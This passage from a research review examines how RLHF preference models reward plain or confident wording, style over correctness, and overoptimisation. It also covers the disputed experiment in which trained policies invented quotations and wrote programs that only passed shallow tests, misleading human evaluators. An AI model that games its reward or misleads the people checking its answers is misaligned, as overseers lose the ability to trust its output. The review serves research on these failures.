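The preference model scored the plain wording 5.9 higher than the hedged wording and 3.2 higher than the emphatic one. From these gaps, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that raters would choose the plain wording over the hedged one 99.7% of the time and over the emphatic one 96% of the time. The preference model therefore penalised emphatic certainty too, though less than hedging.

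Zhou and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in the four datasets behind this preference model, including OpenAI's comparisons of summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Emphatic expressions were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. In direct comparisons, plain text won about 9% more often than either hedged or emphatic text.

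A 9% difference corresponds to a lead of well under 0.5, so the preference model seems to have exaggerated its raters' dislike of hedging many times over. The comparison isn't quite fair, however, because a hedge makes up much of a one-line answer about a capital city but may be a single phrase in a long summary. Raters might also dislike hedges more on easy questions like these than the datasets suggest.

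These results correct a common account of RLHF. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) argues that raters reward confident fluency and penalise admissions of uncertainty, so training produces models that "speak as if they know, even when they do not". The paper is philosophical and presents no new data, and for its claim about raters it cites work by Stiennon and colleagues from 2020 on training models to summarise text. Zhou and colleagues' data support the claim that raters penalise admissions of uncertainty, but raters in their four datasets did not favour emphatic certainty over plain statements. Other groups of raters may differ, since Reddit users favoured definitive answers in the data that Movva and colleagues analysed.

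A policy penalised only for hedging can drop the hedges and state everything plainly, whereas one rewarded for emphatic certainty would often say that it was sure. Plain statements may mislead users just as much, because people in Zhou and colleagues' experiment relied on them almost as often as on emphatic ones. Dropping the hedges also removes information about which answers are more likely to be wrong. When the researchers asked nine chat models to express their confidence on multiple-choice questions, 53% of the emphatic answers were right, compared with 32% of the hedged ones.

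Zhou and colleagues also found that the base and supervised fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 produced more hedges than emphatic expressions, while the version trained with RLHF did the opposite. A penalty on hedging might be enough to produce this reversal, even if raters don't reward emphasis. The prompts asked the models to express confidence or doubt, which discouraged plain answers, and the preference model above scored emphatic wording well above hedged wording. The versions of GPT-3 may also have differed in ways other than RLHF.

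DeVilling usefully distinguishes a model's internal probabilities from its wording. A model that assigns 70% to its answers and is right 70% of the time is well calibrated, but if it states every answer without hedging, users can't tell which ones to check. DeVilling goes too far in claiming that under RLHF "truth carries no gradient", meaning that training does nothing to reward it. In Sharma and colleagues' regression, truthfulness made raters more likely to prefer an answer, so they reward it at least where they can recognise it.

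### Correct answers in a plainer style

Benchmarks measure how well preference models recognise truth by testing them on answers already known to be right or wrong. The first widely used one, *RewardBench* (2024), covers chat, reasoning and safety. In benchmarks of this kind, a stronger language model often wrote the better answer in a pair and a weaker one wrote the worse answer, so a preference model could do well by recognising the stronger model's style.

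In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent this by having the same model, GPT-4o, write most of the right and wrong answers. In one example, a preference model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence answer saying that the Schrödinger's cat thought experiment illustrates superposition. It gave 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which makes it wrong. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66.

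The benchmark has about 1,300 prompts, each with a right and a wrong answer in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with headings and lists. Comparing every right version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The results for three of the nearly 40 models tested show how much style matters:

| Preference model | Accuracy when the right answer has the more elaborate style | Accuracy when both have the same style | Accuracy when the wrong answer has the more elaborate style |
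|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The Skywork model had the highest average accuracy. Its log-odds of picking the right answer were about 1.1 when both answers had the same style. A more elaborate style added about 1.0 if the right answer had it and subtracted about 1.2 if the wrong one did. Style and correctness therefore mattered about equally, and nearly cancelled out when they conflicted. On maths problems where the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, the model picked the right answer only 28.4% of the time. SOLAR favoured plain answers, so a preference for elaborate style isn't inevitable.

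RM-Bench does not include human choices on its pairs, but ratings from Wu and Aji's crowdworkers allow a rough comparison. Based on those ratings, crowdworkers would pick the right answer 71% of the time when only the right answer was long, 59% when both were long, and 42% when only the wrong one was long. The Skywork model did better in all three conditions, although style shifted its log-odds nearly twice as much as length shifted the crowdworkers'. The questions and errors differed, but the comparison suggests that a preference model can have a stronger style bias than ordinary raters and still pick the right answer at least as often.

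Scoring each quality separately did not solve the problem. NVIDIA's Nemotron gives correctness and verbosity their own scores. Liu, Yao and colleagues found that its correctness score clearly separated right from wrong answers only on safety questions, where one answer refuses a harmful request and the other helps. On maths and code, the scores of right and wrong answers overlapped heavily.

The "same style" condition isn't perfectly controlled either. In the chat questions, the detailed wrong answers averaged 406 tokens (words or parts of words) and the right ones 351. Some apparent failures to notice errors may therefore come from a preference for longer answers. The chat section is also small, with 129 prompts.

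### Newer scores on factual errors

Preference models have since become better at recognising factual errors. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced pairs of answers with sets of four. In most sections only one of the four is right, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. Most of the prompts came from real chatbot conversations that earlier benchmarks had not used. Preference models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench, perhaps partly because developers had tuned their models to the older test.

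The Skywork model that led RM-Bench scored 69.9% on the factuality section of RewardBench 2. A later model in the same series, also with 8 billion parameters, scored 84.6% and had the highest overall average, 84.1%. A language model trained to act as a judge had the best factuality score among the leading models, 87.2%. General-purpose models used as judges scored from 67.4% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 82.7% (Claude Opus 4).

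These figures don't show whether the style bias has shrunk, because RewardBench 2 does not vary style separately from correctness. Its factuality labels also depend on two language models that judged each answer. The researchers kept only the answers on which both models agreed, and spot-checked the labels by hand. An answer with an error that both models missed would be labelled correct, and a preference model that missed the same error would be scored as right.

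Both benchmarks were still in use in 2026. *AdaJudge* (2026) evaluates preference models on RM-Bench, including the condition where the right answer has the simpler style. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) uses RewardBench 2 to test language models as judges, and sets aside 100 cases from each of five sections to develop the judges' instructions. This separation matters for any widely used benchmark because a judge developed on the test questions may score higher on them without getting better at finding errors elsewhere.

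### From test scores to trained policies

A high benchmark score is useful to a developer only if it predicts a better policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training a policy with each of nine preference models. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and had every preference model score them. For each preference model, they paired its top-scoring answer to a prompt, as the chosen answer, with a lower-ranked one. They then used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama on each preference model's pairs and put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes over six days without knowing which model was which.

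The best copy scored 38 points higher than the untrained Llama, which corresponds to winning about 55% of votes against it. Four of the nine copies did no better than the original, including the one trained with Nemotron, by far the largest of the nine preference models. All nine preference models were popular and had scored high on RewardBench, but among them a higher RewardBench score correlated with a worse result on the Arena.

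The best predictor of a policy's final rating was how often its preference model agreed with individual human votes on other Arena comparisons. How closely the preference model's ranking of whole language models matched people's ranking had almost no predictive value. Frick and colleagues, who released the tests as a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations, report a correlation of 0.77 between their test scores and the policies' final ratings. They tested only nine preference models, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and they had compared many possible predictors.

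A preference model's score in its worst category predicted the outcome better than its average score. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any weak area during training. This is plausible, but the study trained its policies with DPO on a fixed set of answers, which gave them less opportunity to exploit weaknesses than PPO would have.

Success was measured by the votes of Arena users, so a preference model that rewards attractive errors could count as a good one if those users like the errors. The benchmark also includes questions with known answers, on which preference models must choose between a right and a wrong answer from the same language model. The nine preference models used in training were right 54–77% of the time on a broad test of academic knowledge and 53–59% of the time on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. The GPQA scores are close to guessing,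 and most raters could not check those answers either.

Malik and colleagues partly repeated the experiment in 2025 with more preference models, 113 in total, but used standard tests instead of human votes to measure performance. The tests covered maths, coding, factual questions and other tasks, with answers chosen by best-of-16 sampling. RewardBench 2 scores correlated with the results at 0.87, and the benchmark's factuality section was the best single predictor. This is encouraging for truthfulness because it suggests that a preference model which recognises false statements also selects better answers on other tasks.

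They also trained policies with PPO against 17 preference models. The benchmark could identify poor preference models but not rank the good ones. Preference models with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality. Liu, Yao and colleagues had run a smaller check with four preference models and found a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench scores and PPO results, which could be due to chance (p = 0.07). None of these follow-ups measured how often ordinary users accept the trained policy's false answers.

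### Biases that training may not use

If a base policy hedges in only 2% of its answers, even a very large penalty on hedging changes the wording of only about 2% of them. A much smaller score advantage for lists could affect far more answers if the policy already uses lists half the time. GPT-4o wrote the pairs in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* under instructions to add a feature, so they don't show how often another policy would add it unprompted. Shapira and colleagues' score gaps between agreeing and correcting answers have the same limitation.

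Features also trade off against each other during training. A vague answer may score higher for its vagueness but lose more for leaving out what the user asked for. Changing one feature at a time correctly measures its separate effect, but training optimises the total score. The optimisation procedure can also matter a lot. Sharma and colleagues found that best-of-N sampling reduced some forms of sycophancy that increased during reinforcement learning with the same preference model.

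In Malik and colleagues' PPO experiments, the outcome depended on whether the preference model and the policy came from the same family of language models. When they came from different families, the policy often failed to improve, even with a preference model near the top of the benchmark. Changing the strength of the KL penalty did not fix this. We therefore can't predict a preference model's effect from its score on a fixed set of answers unless we also know which policy it will train.

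A preference model can pass every test and still reward features that researchers did not think to vary. A policy trained against that model can drift towards those features because they raise its score. To find them, and to learn whether they make answers less truthful, researchers have to train a policy and check what it writes.

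## The disputed experiment on RLHF and misled evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained policies on questions with known answers and paid people to judge the output, so they could compare human approval with the true reward before and after training. Earlier studies had mostly made models mislead people on purpose. Sharma and colleagues, for instance, told models to deceive in order to obtain persuasive falsehoods. Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary training has the same effect when nobody intends it, which they called "U-Sophistry" (U for unintended). They concluded that it does, and presented the work at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Three other researchers later examined the code and found problems that put this conclusion in doubt, especially for one of the two tasks.

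### Two tasks and three training rewards

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. Three to five people with no time limit had settled the correct answer to each question. Wen and colleagues reduced the four options to two, the correct one and the most popular wrong one. The policy had to pick an option and argue for it. The programming task used APPS, a set of difficult algorithmic problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests supplied with the problem, 34 on average.

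The base policies were two small open models, Llama 2 7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder 7B for programming. The researchers fine-tuned them on example answers and then trained them with PPO. For reading, they did separate PPO runs with two preference models. The task-specific one had learned from 8,525 human judgements of arguments about QuALITY questions, which an earlier study had collected without a time limit. The general one had learned from 38,716 comparisons by Chatbot Arena users.

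The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a preference model, so they used a simple rule for the programming reward. In a pilot, people checking programs had written an average of 2.4 simple tests for each. The researchers therefore gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest APPS tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise. This reward later correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as people's verdicts correlated with one another (0.63) and more closely than true correctness did (0.49).

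The raters for the reading task were 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, hired through the freelancing site Upwork. They saw the passage, the question and the policy's argument, and had three minutes to decide which option was right. For the programming task, ten computer science and electronic engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. The researchers had hired more people for both tasks but dropped those who did badly in training, including some who agreed blindly with the arguments or pasted in text that looked like ChatGPT's. Raters earned more for correct verdicts, did not know which policy had written an answer, and never saw the same question twice.

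Wen and colleagues call their evaluators experts. They had relevant skills but only three minutes. Most people need about 15 minutes to read a 5,000-token passage, so the evaluators only had time to search it for the relevant part.

### Approval, correctness and false positives

Raters gave their confidence that an answer was correct as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval.

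| Training reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | False positive rate, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific preference model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preference model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

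Correctness barely changed, falling by 1.8 points with the general preference model. When raters judged outputs from the language model trained with the task-specific preference model, they were wrong more often than chance.

It is possible to work out which answers gained the extra approval. Every approved answer is either right or wrong, and every wrong verdict is either an approved wrong answer or a rejected right one. It follows that

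change in approved wrong answers = (change in approval + change in wrong verdicts − change in correctness) / 2.

For the general preference model, approved wrong answers rose by (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8) / 2 = 9.3 points as a share of all answers, so almost all of the 9.4-point gain in approval went to wrong answers. If correctness stayed exactly level, the same is true of programming, and the task-specific preference model did even worse, because approved wrong answers rose by nearly 11 points while approved right answers fell by nearly 5.

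The false positive rates come from questions that both the base policy and the trained policy got wrong, so they compare the two policies on the same questions. Each experiment had only about 100 of these, but rises of 18 to 24 points are still unlikely to be due to chance. Most raters made more errors on the trained policy's answers than on the base policy's, so a few gullible raters did not produce the result. With the two preference models, this was true of 71% and 76% of the readers (p = 0.003 in both cases). It was also true of nine of the ten students, although with so few people that result is borderline (p = 0.049).

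Wen and colleagues found no sign that raters checked the trained policy's answers less carefully. The students spent slightly longer on its programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied. The readers used up their three minutes with both policies. That rules out laziness, but it also means the time limit restricted them, and the study did not test how many errors they would have caught with more time.

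### How the wrong answers became more convincing

Both reading policies invented evidence, but the base policy's was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and some of its arguments started in favour of one option and ended in favour of the other. After training, the arguments were consistent and any fallacies were subtler. One question was about the effect of redirecting funds to open-access journals. The trained policy chose the wrong option, that publishers would gain money, and supported it with invented quotations full of economic statistics. The rater agreed and gave the statistics as a reason. In other cases, the trained policy picked real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong option, which could mislead even a rater who looked them up.

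The trained programming policy wrote wrong programs that passed all three to five tests a student typically tried, whereas the base policy's wrong programs usually failed the first one. In one case, the trained policy's program passed all the students' tests but failed almost three quarters of the APPS tests. The base policy's program for the same problem passed more than twice as many APPS tests, but its clear structure let the student find the mistake. Programs written after training had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so students relied on testing instead of reading the code. These programs also contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that students looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

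Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs from the policy's internal activations. They adapted a method that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to insert flaws into its code, but on their own policy it did little better than guessing. They take this as evidence that misleading behaviour which emerges from training differs from the kind researchers build in. The method may instead have failed because the trained policy had no internal representation of its programs as wrong.

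The researchers tested whether the flawed rewards were responsible by training further policies on true correctness and having raters judge answers to 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less. Human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading task, this reward did not reward the policy for explaining its answers well, and raters often said they were unsure. This comparison is good evidence that the persuasive errors came from what the reward measured rather than from PPO itself. It can't show whether the flaws in the reward were typical of RLHF.

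### A policy and a preference model without the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) had planned to build on the experiment, and started by re-running its code on the reading task with the general preference model. They reported the results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, in ICLR's blog-post track. The preference model's score rose during training while accuracy fell slightly, as in the original. But their trained policies answered about 98% of questions with the same letter, A in some runs and B in others. The fine-tuned base policy that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B 88.5% of the time.

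The cause seemed to be that the code cut off each passage after about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened passages and judged that about 86–88% of the shortened ones lacked enough information to determine the answer. A policy that got every answerable question right and guessed on the others would be right about 56–57% of the time. The original policy started at about 52% and ended at about 50%, so its accuracy stayed close to chance. The finding that correctness did not improve is much weaker because there were only about five points to gain.

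The preference models saw even less of the story than the policy did. During training they received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but none of the passage. The task-specific one had also learned from human judgements without seeing the passage. Both could distinguish genuine quotations from invented ones only by how plausible they sounded. This is an extreme case of the rater in the theory who sees only part of what happened. Chandna and colleagues find it natural that the policy learned to make up evidence, since it lacked most of the story and the preference models could not catch inventions.

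They also object that the paper discloses none of this. That is slightly too strong, since an appendix table lists the inputs to the task-specific preference model, and the passage is not among them. But the table also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, even though the policy saw the beginning of it, so readers could easily have taken the omission for shorthand. The paper does not mention that the passages were shortened.

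The run trained on true correctness is harder to explain this way. If it used the same shortened passages, correctness could rise only through the few questions that were still answerable, or through clues in the wording of the options. The policy could then have learned a little about which answers were right when its reward depended on correctness. In that case, shortening the passages for the preference model may have mattered more than shortening them for the policy, but neither group tested the two separately.

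### The re-run with the full story

Chandna and colleagues then gave the whole story to both the policy and the preference model. It was too long for Llama 2, so they switched to Llama 3.1. They also had the policy reason before choosing an option, instead of choosing first and then defending its choice. With these changes, PPO training against a general preference model raised the policy's accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the preference model's score rose too.

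The new prompts also included an instruction to give low scores to wrong answers and a description of a checker that marks which quotations match the story word for word. With that help, a preference model can penalise invented quotations even if it is poor at following the story. The re-run therefore corrected the original faults but also made the preference model's job easier than in most RLHF.

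To isolate the effect of the missing text, the researchers kept the new model and prompts but again withheld the story from the preference model and shortened it for the policy. Accuracy dropped to little better than guessing, which is strong evidence that the full story produced most of the gain. But the researchers define reward hacking as accuracy falling while the score rises, and that no longer happened, even with the faults still in place. This contradicts their summary, which attributes the reward hacking in the original "entirely" to those faults. The new model or the new prompts must have made some difference too, but the researchers did not test these separately.

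It is also unclear how much of the effect disappeared in the re-run. In the original study, correctness fell by only 1.8 points, from one near-chance level to another. A policy whose score rises while its accuracy stays at chance would also be learning something other than the right answers. Wen and colleagues set out to measure whether people found such answers more convincing, but the re-run had no human raters.

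For the same reason, we cannot infer from the rise to 72% whether the remaining 28% of answers, which are wrong, became more persuasive. If raters accepted 47% of wrong answers before training and 70% after, as in the original experiment, approved wrong answers would still fall from about 24% of all answers to about 20%. A user would be misled less often overall, but would be less likely to notice any given error. Measuring both effects requires people to judge the new policy's answers.

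Chandna and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. Each run needed eight high-end graphics processors for about three days, and their academic budget allowed only one run at a time. They re-ran one of the three experiments. They expect the task-specific preference model to have the same faults, since it wasn't given the story either, but they did not train a policy against a corrected version. They don't dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and they note that this has happened in deployed systems trained on feedback from users. They object that this experiment provides little evidence about how often the incentive has an effect in ordinary RLHF with paid raters.

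### Whether the limited information was realistic

Wen and colleagues described their method as a "standard RLHF pipeline". When Chandna and colleagues contacted them, they answered that the flaws in the preference models were part of the design, because realistic human evaluation involves limited information and shortened text. Wen added that the human judges in the earlier study, whose verdicts trained the task-specific preference model, had not seen the full story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges, unlike the preference model, had other aids for telling good arguments from bad ones.

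The reply is partly right about raters. Few people paid per comparison will read 5,000 tokens to check one answer, and in earlier experiments raters missed errors they could have found with a minute's search. A preference model trained on such judgements learns little about whether an answer agrees with the source.

Even so, the hurried readers gave correct verdicts on 57–59% of answers before RLHF. In the invented example from the theory, a true answer that won 58% of comparisons was enough for strong optimisation to make the false one rare. A preference model trained on comparisons from raters like these could learn a similar preference for true answers if it is given the story, but has almost no way to do so without it. That preference might not last. After the policy had trained against the task-specific preference model, the readers' verdicts were correct only 41.5% of the time, so a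 developer who collected new comparisons from them could have trained the next preference model to favour wrong answers.

The reply is weaker for the policy, the model that answers the questions. Raters' lack of time is no reason to hide the story from it. A developer with limited computing power might have to shorten long inputs, but would normally avoid training on questions that had become unanswerable. The most truthful response to such a question would usually be that the text does not settle the matter, but the task did not offer that option.

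The two groups also mean different things by "intended". Wen and colleagues did not prompt their policies to deceive, train them on examples of deception or design a reward for it, so the persuasion was unintended in their sense. Chandna and colleagues think the set-up is closer to the deliberate demonstrations that Wen and colleagues wanted to avoid, because it left the policies almost no way to raise their scores except persuasion. Both descriptions are accurate, but the important question for a developer is whether their own pipeline withholds the same information, which doesn't depend on whether the persuasion in this experiment was intended.

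### The programming result

The critique weakens the programming experiment less. The students could run the code and the reward came from real tests, so the problem of the missing story did not arise. Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code cut off problem descriptions after 384 tokens, truncating roughly 30–35% of them, and also limited the policy's programs to 384 tokens. Because longer programs would lose their endings, training could favour dense code, which is harder for students to read. This could explain part of the drop in readability. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the policy without these limits, so the size of the effect is unknown.

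The programming result has a different weakness as evidence about preference models, because the experiment did not use one. The researchers chose the reward to imitate the students' habit of trying a couple of simple tests. Training then produced programs that passed simple tests, and the students, who mostly wrote simple tests, approved them more often. The design nearly guaranteed this outcome, although the programs passed students' tests that were new to the policy. The experiment shows what happens when a reward copies shallow checking. A preference model trained on many students' verdicts might copy it too, or it might learn to recognise faulty logic that individual students missed.

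### What survives the critique

Other researchers had already cited the original result as evidence about RLHF in general. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on how small changes in a reward can cause large changes in a policy, describes a "performance illusion" inherent in standard RLHF pipelines and bases this on the 9.4-point rise in approval and 1.8-point fall in correctness. Those figures are results from the one experiment that Chandna and colleagues re-ran, and they can't support a claim about standard pipelines.

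No later study appears to have repeated the human evaluation with the faults corrected. The closest is *Machine Bullshit* (2025), which found that RLHF increased evaluators' satisfaction along with the frequency of misleading language, such as unverified claims and statements that are true but give a false impression. It used different tasks, however, and measured how often each kind of misleading language appeared without testing whether people could still tell right answers from wrong ones.

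The most useful part of the original result may be one that the critique does not affect. The policy learned arguments that satisfied preference models with no access to the story, and those arguments also misled human readers who had the story in front of them, at least when they had only three minutes to use it. So a preference model that cannot check the truth rewards plausible arguments, which can also mislead people who are able to check.

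It is unclear how many ordinary preference models are in that position. When a user supplies a document, a developer can include it in the preference model's input, and the re-run suggests that this can make a large difference. Most factual questions come without a document, so the preference model has to rely on what it learned in training. The preference models that Frick and colleagues tested scored close to chance on very difficult science questions, where they were in not much better a position than a judge without the story. The best of them did far better on broader academic knowledge. The same preference model may therefore reward correct answers on subjects it knows well but merely plausible ones on subjects it knows little about.

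## Training experiments on truthfulness and calibration

Wen and colleagues paid people to judge a policy's answers before and after training. This is expensive, so most training experiments replace the human judges with cheaper checks, such as a test with an answer key or a set of facts to compare with what the assistant tells a user. The first experiment in this line of work used a second preference model.

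### Overoptimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a preference model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project as the "gold" model, treating its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers set aside a tenth of these pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller proxy preference models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and had the gold model score the policy's answers.

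The gold score rose at first, then levelled off and fell while the proxy score kept rising. This is overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved as d, the square root of its KL divergence from the base policy. With the base policy's average gold score set to zero, the gold score R followed two formulas:

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

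Here α reflects how quickly optimisation improves the answers early on, and β how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak for best-of-N at d = α/(2β), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Beyond that point, the gold model scores the policy's answers below the base policy's, although the proxy still scores them higher.

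Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fit the curves, without a theory that predicted them. The second can't be right very close to the base policy, where its slope is infinite. They chose the first using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. The KL divergence of best-of-N is log N − (N−1)/N, which is 1.8 for N = 16 and only 10 for N = 60,000, so this method stays fairly close to the base policy. Reinforcement learning moves much further from the base policy in KL divergence for the same improvement, so a given KL divergence doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation under both methods.

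Larger proxies postponed the decline. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every proxy, while β fell smoothly with size. Small changes in β have a large effect because the peak's distance from the base policy grows exponentially with α/β. If β fell from α/3 to α/4, the peak would be 2.7 times further from the base policy and about twice as high.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Training on four times as many comparisons improved the proxies, but going over the same comparisons four times did not. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same distance.

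The KL penalty was less useful than its usual justification suggests. At any distance from the base policy, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty only made the policy stop sooner, which a developer could also do by ending the run early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

### Why the gold score falls

Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. Among answers with a given proxy score, the average gold score then lies above the overall average by

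(lead on the proxy) × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

If the two variances are equal, an answer that leads by 2 points on the proxy leads by 1 on average on the gold model, so more optimisation still makes answers better, though by half as much as the proxy indicates. For the gold score to fall, there must be a different kind of error, which Gao and colleagues attribute mostly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy learns to reward length, and the policy then writes answers so long that the extra length no longer helps.

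Fresh comparisons should reduce this second kind of error. If a developer splits the same total distance into k equal rounds and trains a new preference model for each, the formula becomes d(α − β log d + β log k). At the distance where the gain from a single round peaks, four rounds would give about 2.4 times as much. This assumes that α and β stay constant and that the distances add up, neither of which Gao and colleagues tested. The result gives a reason for Anthropic's weekly retraining, and Bai and colleagues found that raters preferred the models it produced.

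The gold model had learned from the choices of OpenAI's raters, so its score is a proxy for human approval, and the experiment does not measure the gap between approval and truth. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation. If the raters tended to accept a certain kind of confident error, the gold model would reward it too, and a policy stopped exactly when its gold score peaked might produce more of that error than the base policy did.

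### The return on more comparisons

Gao and colleagues found no neat formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They treat the gold scores of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, and the best of n normal draws is expected to lie no more than σ√(2 log n) above the average. A policy that has moved by a KL divergence of K can't gain more than σ√(2K) either. Putting the two limits together gives

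gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The practical advice is to let K grow in step with log M. A policy that moves less wastes some of the data, and one that moves further risks overoptimisation.

The derivation assumes that comparisons carry no information about answers outside them, but a preference model is meant to generalise to new answers. The experiments are therefore more persuasive than the proof. Aouad and colleagues used an NVIDIA preference model with 70 billion parameters as the gold model. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For the smallest proxy, the highest gold score it could reach followed √(log M) almost perfectly (R² = 0.992). Log M fitted almost as well (0.990), and a fit proportional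 to M was poor (0.571). Statistical tests favoured the square root only for the larger proxies.

Both good fits imply steeply diminishing returns. Increasing the number of comparisons, M, 500-fold from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. The pattern held when the researchers sampled the gold model's labels from its Bradley–Terry probabilities, which reversed about a third of them. The researchers selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model rather than training a policy, and they list both policy training and human labels as future work.

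Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model, but it is still prone to overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. The gold measure was how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to human-written ones. Penalising length did not prevent the decline in this measure and may have made it worse.

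### Stated confidence

Calibration studies measure truthfulness more directly, because they compare a model's stated confidence with whether its answers are correct. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked models to answer a question and then rate their confidence from 0 to 10. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, models that had received only supervised fine-tuning gave varied ratings, but versions of the same models trained further with PPO or DPO nearly always gave high ones.

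The researchers tested whether preference models encourage this by adding a random confidence rating, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), to the end of answers from RewardBench. The preference models consistently scored the same answer higher with a high rating than with a low one, even when it was the worse answer in its original pair.

This result can be reconciled with the finding by Zhou and colleagues that a public preference model scored "I'm 100% certain" below a plain statement. Leng and colleagues compared only high confidence ratings with low ones, in reply to a prompt that asked for a rating, so they did not test an answer that says nothing about its confidence. Preference models that mainly dislike doubt could produce both results.

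Leng and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with PPO on about 20,000 prompts and tested them on six sets of questions. They grouped the answers by stated confidence and measured the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. The expected calibration error they report is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size, so a perfectly calibrated model scores zero.

In their results for Llama, PPO mostly improved calibration compared with supervised fine-tuning, although they write that it made calibration worse. On three of the question sets, each tested with and without step-by-step reasoning, the calibration error fell in five of six cases. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it fell from 0.44 to 0.26 with step-by-step reasoning. For Mistral, the error on the same three sets changed by less than 0.015 in either direction.

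Calibration error fell mostly because accuracy rose. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding the accuracy to the error gives an estimate of average confidence. On the maths problems, accuracy rose from 55% to 74%, while estimated average confidence rose from 98.5% to 99.6%, so the policy still claimed near-certainty about almost every answer.

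Ordinary PPO may also have had little chance to inflate the ratings, because its training prompts never asked for any. Leng and colleagues ran a version that did ask, in a quarter of the single-turn prompts, and kept the uncorrected preference model. They meant it as a control for rewards designed to restore calibration, but it is the more direct test of whether a biased preference model makes a policy overconfident. The results below are for Llama, answering without step-by-step reasoning:

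| Test | Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Estimated average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Supervised fine-tuning | 71.8% | 0.208 | 93% |
| CommonsenseQA | PPO | 76.4% | 0.173 | 94% |
| CommonsenseQA | PPO with confidence requests | 77.5% | 0.222 | 99.7% |
| TruthfulQA | Supervised fine-tuning | 41.1% | 0.461 | 87% |
| TruthfulQA | PPO | 46.5% | 0.425 | 89% |
| TruthfulQA | PPO with confidence requests | 44.1% | 0.548 | 99% |

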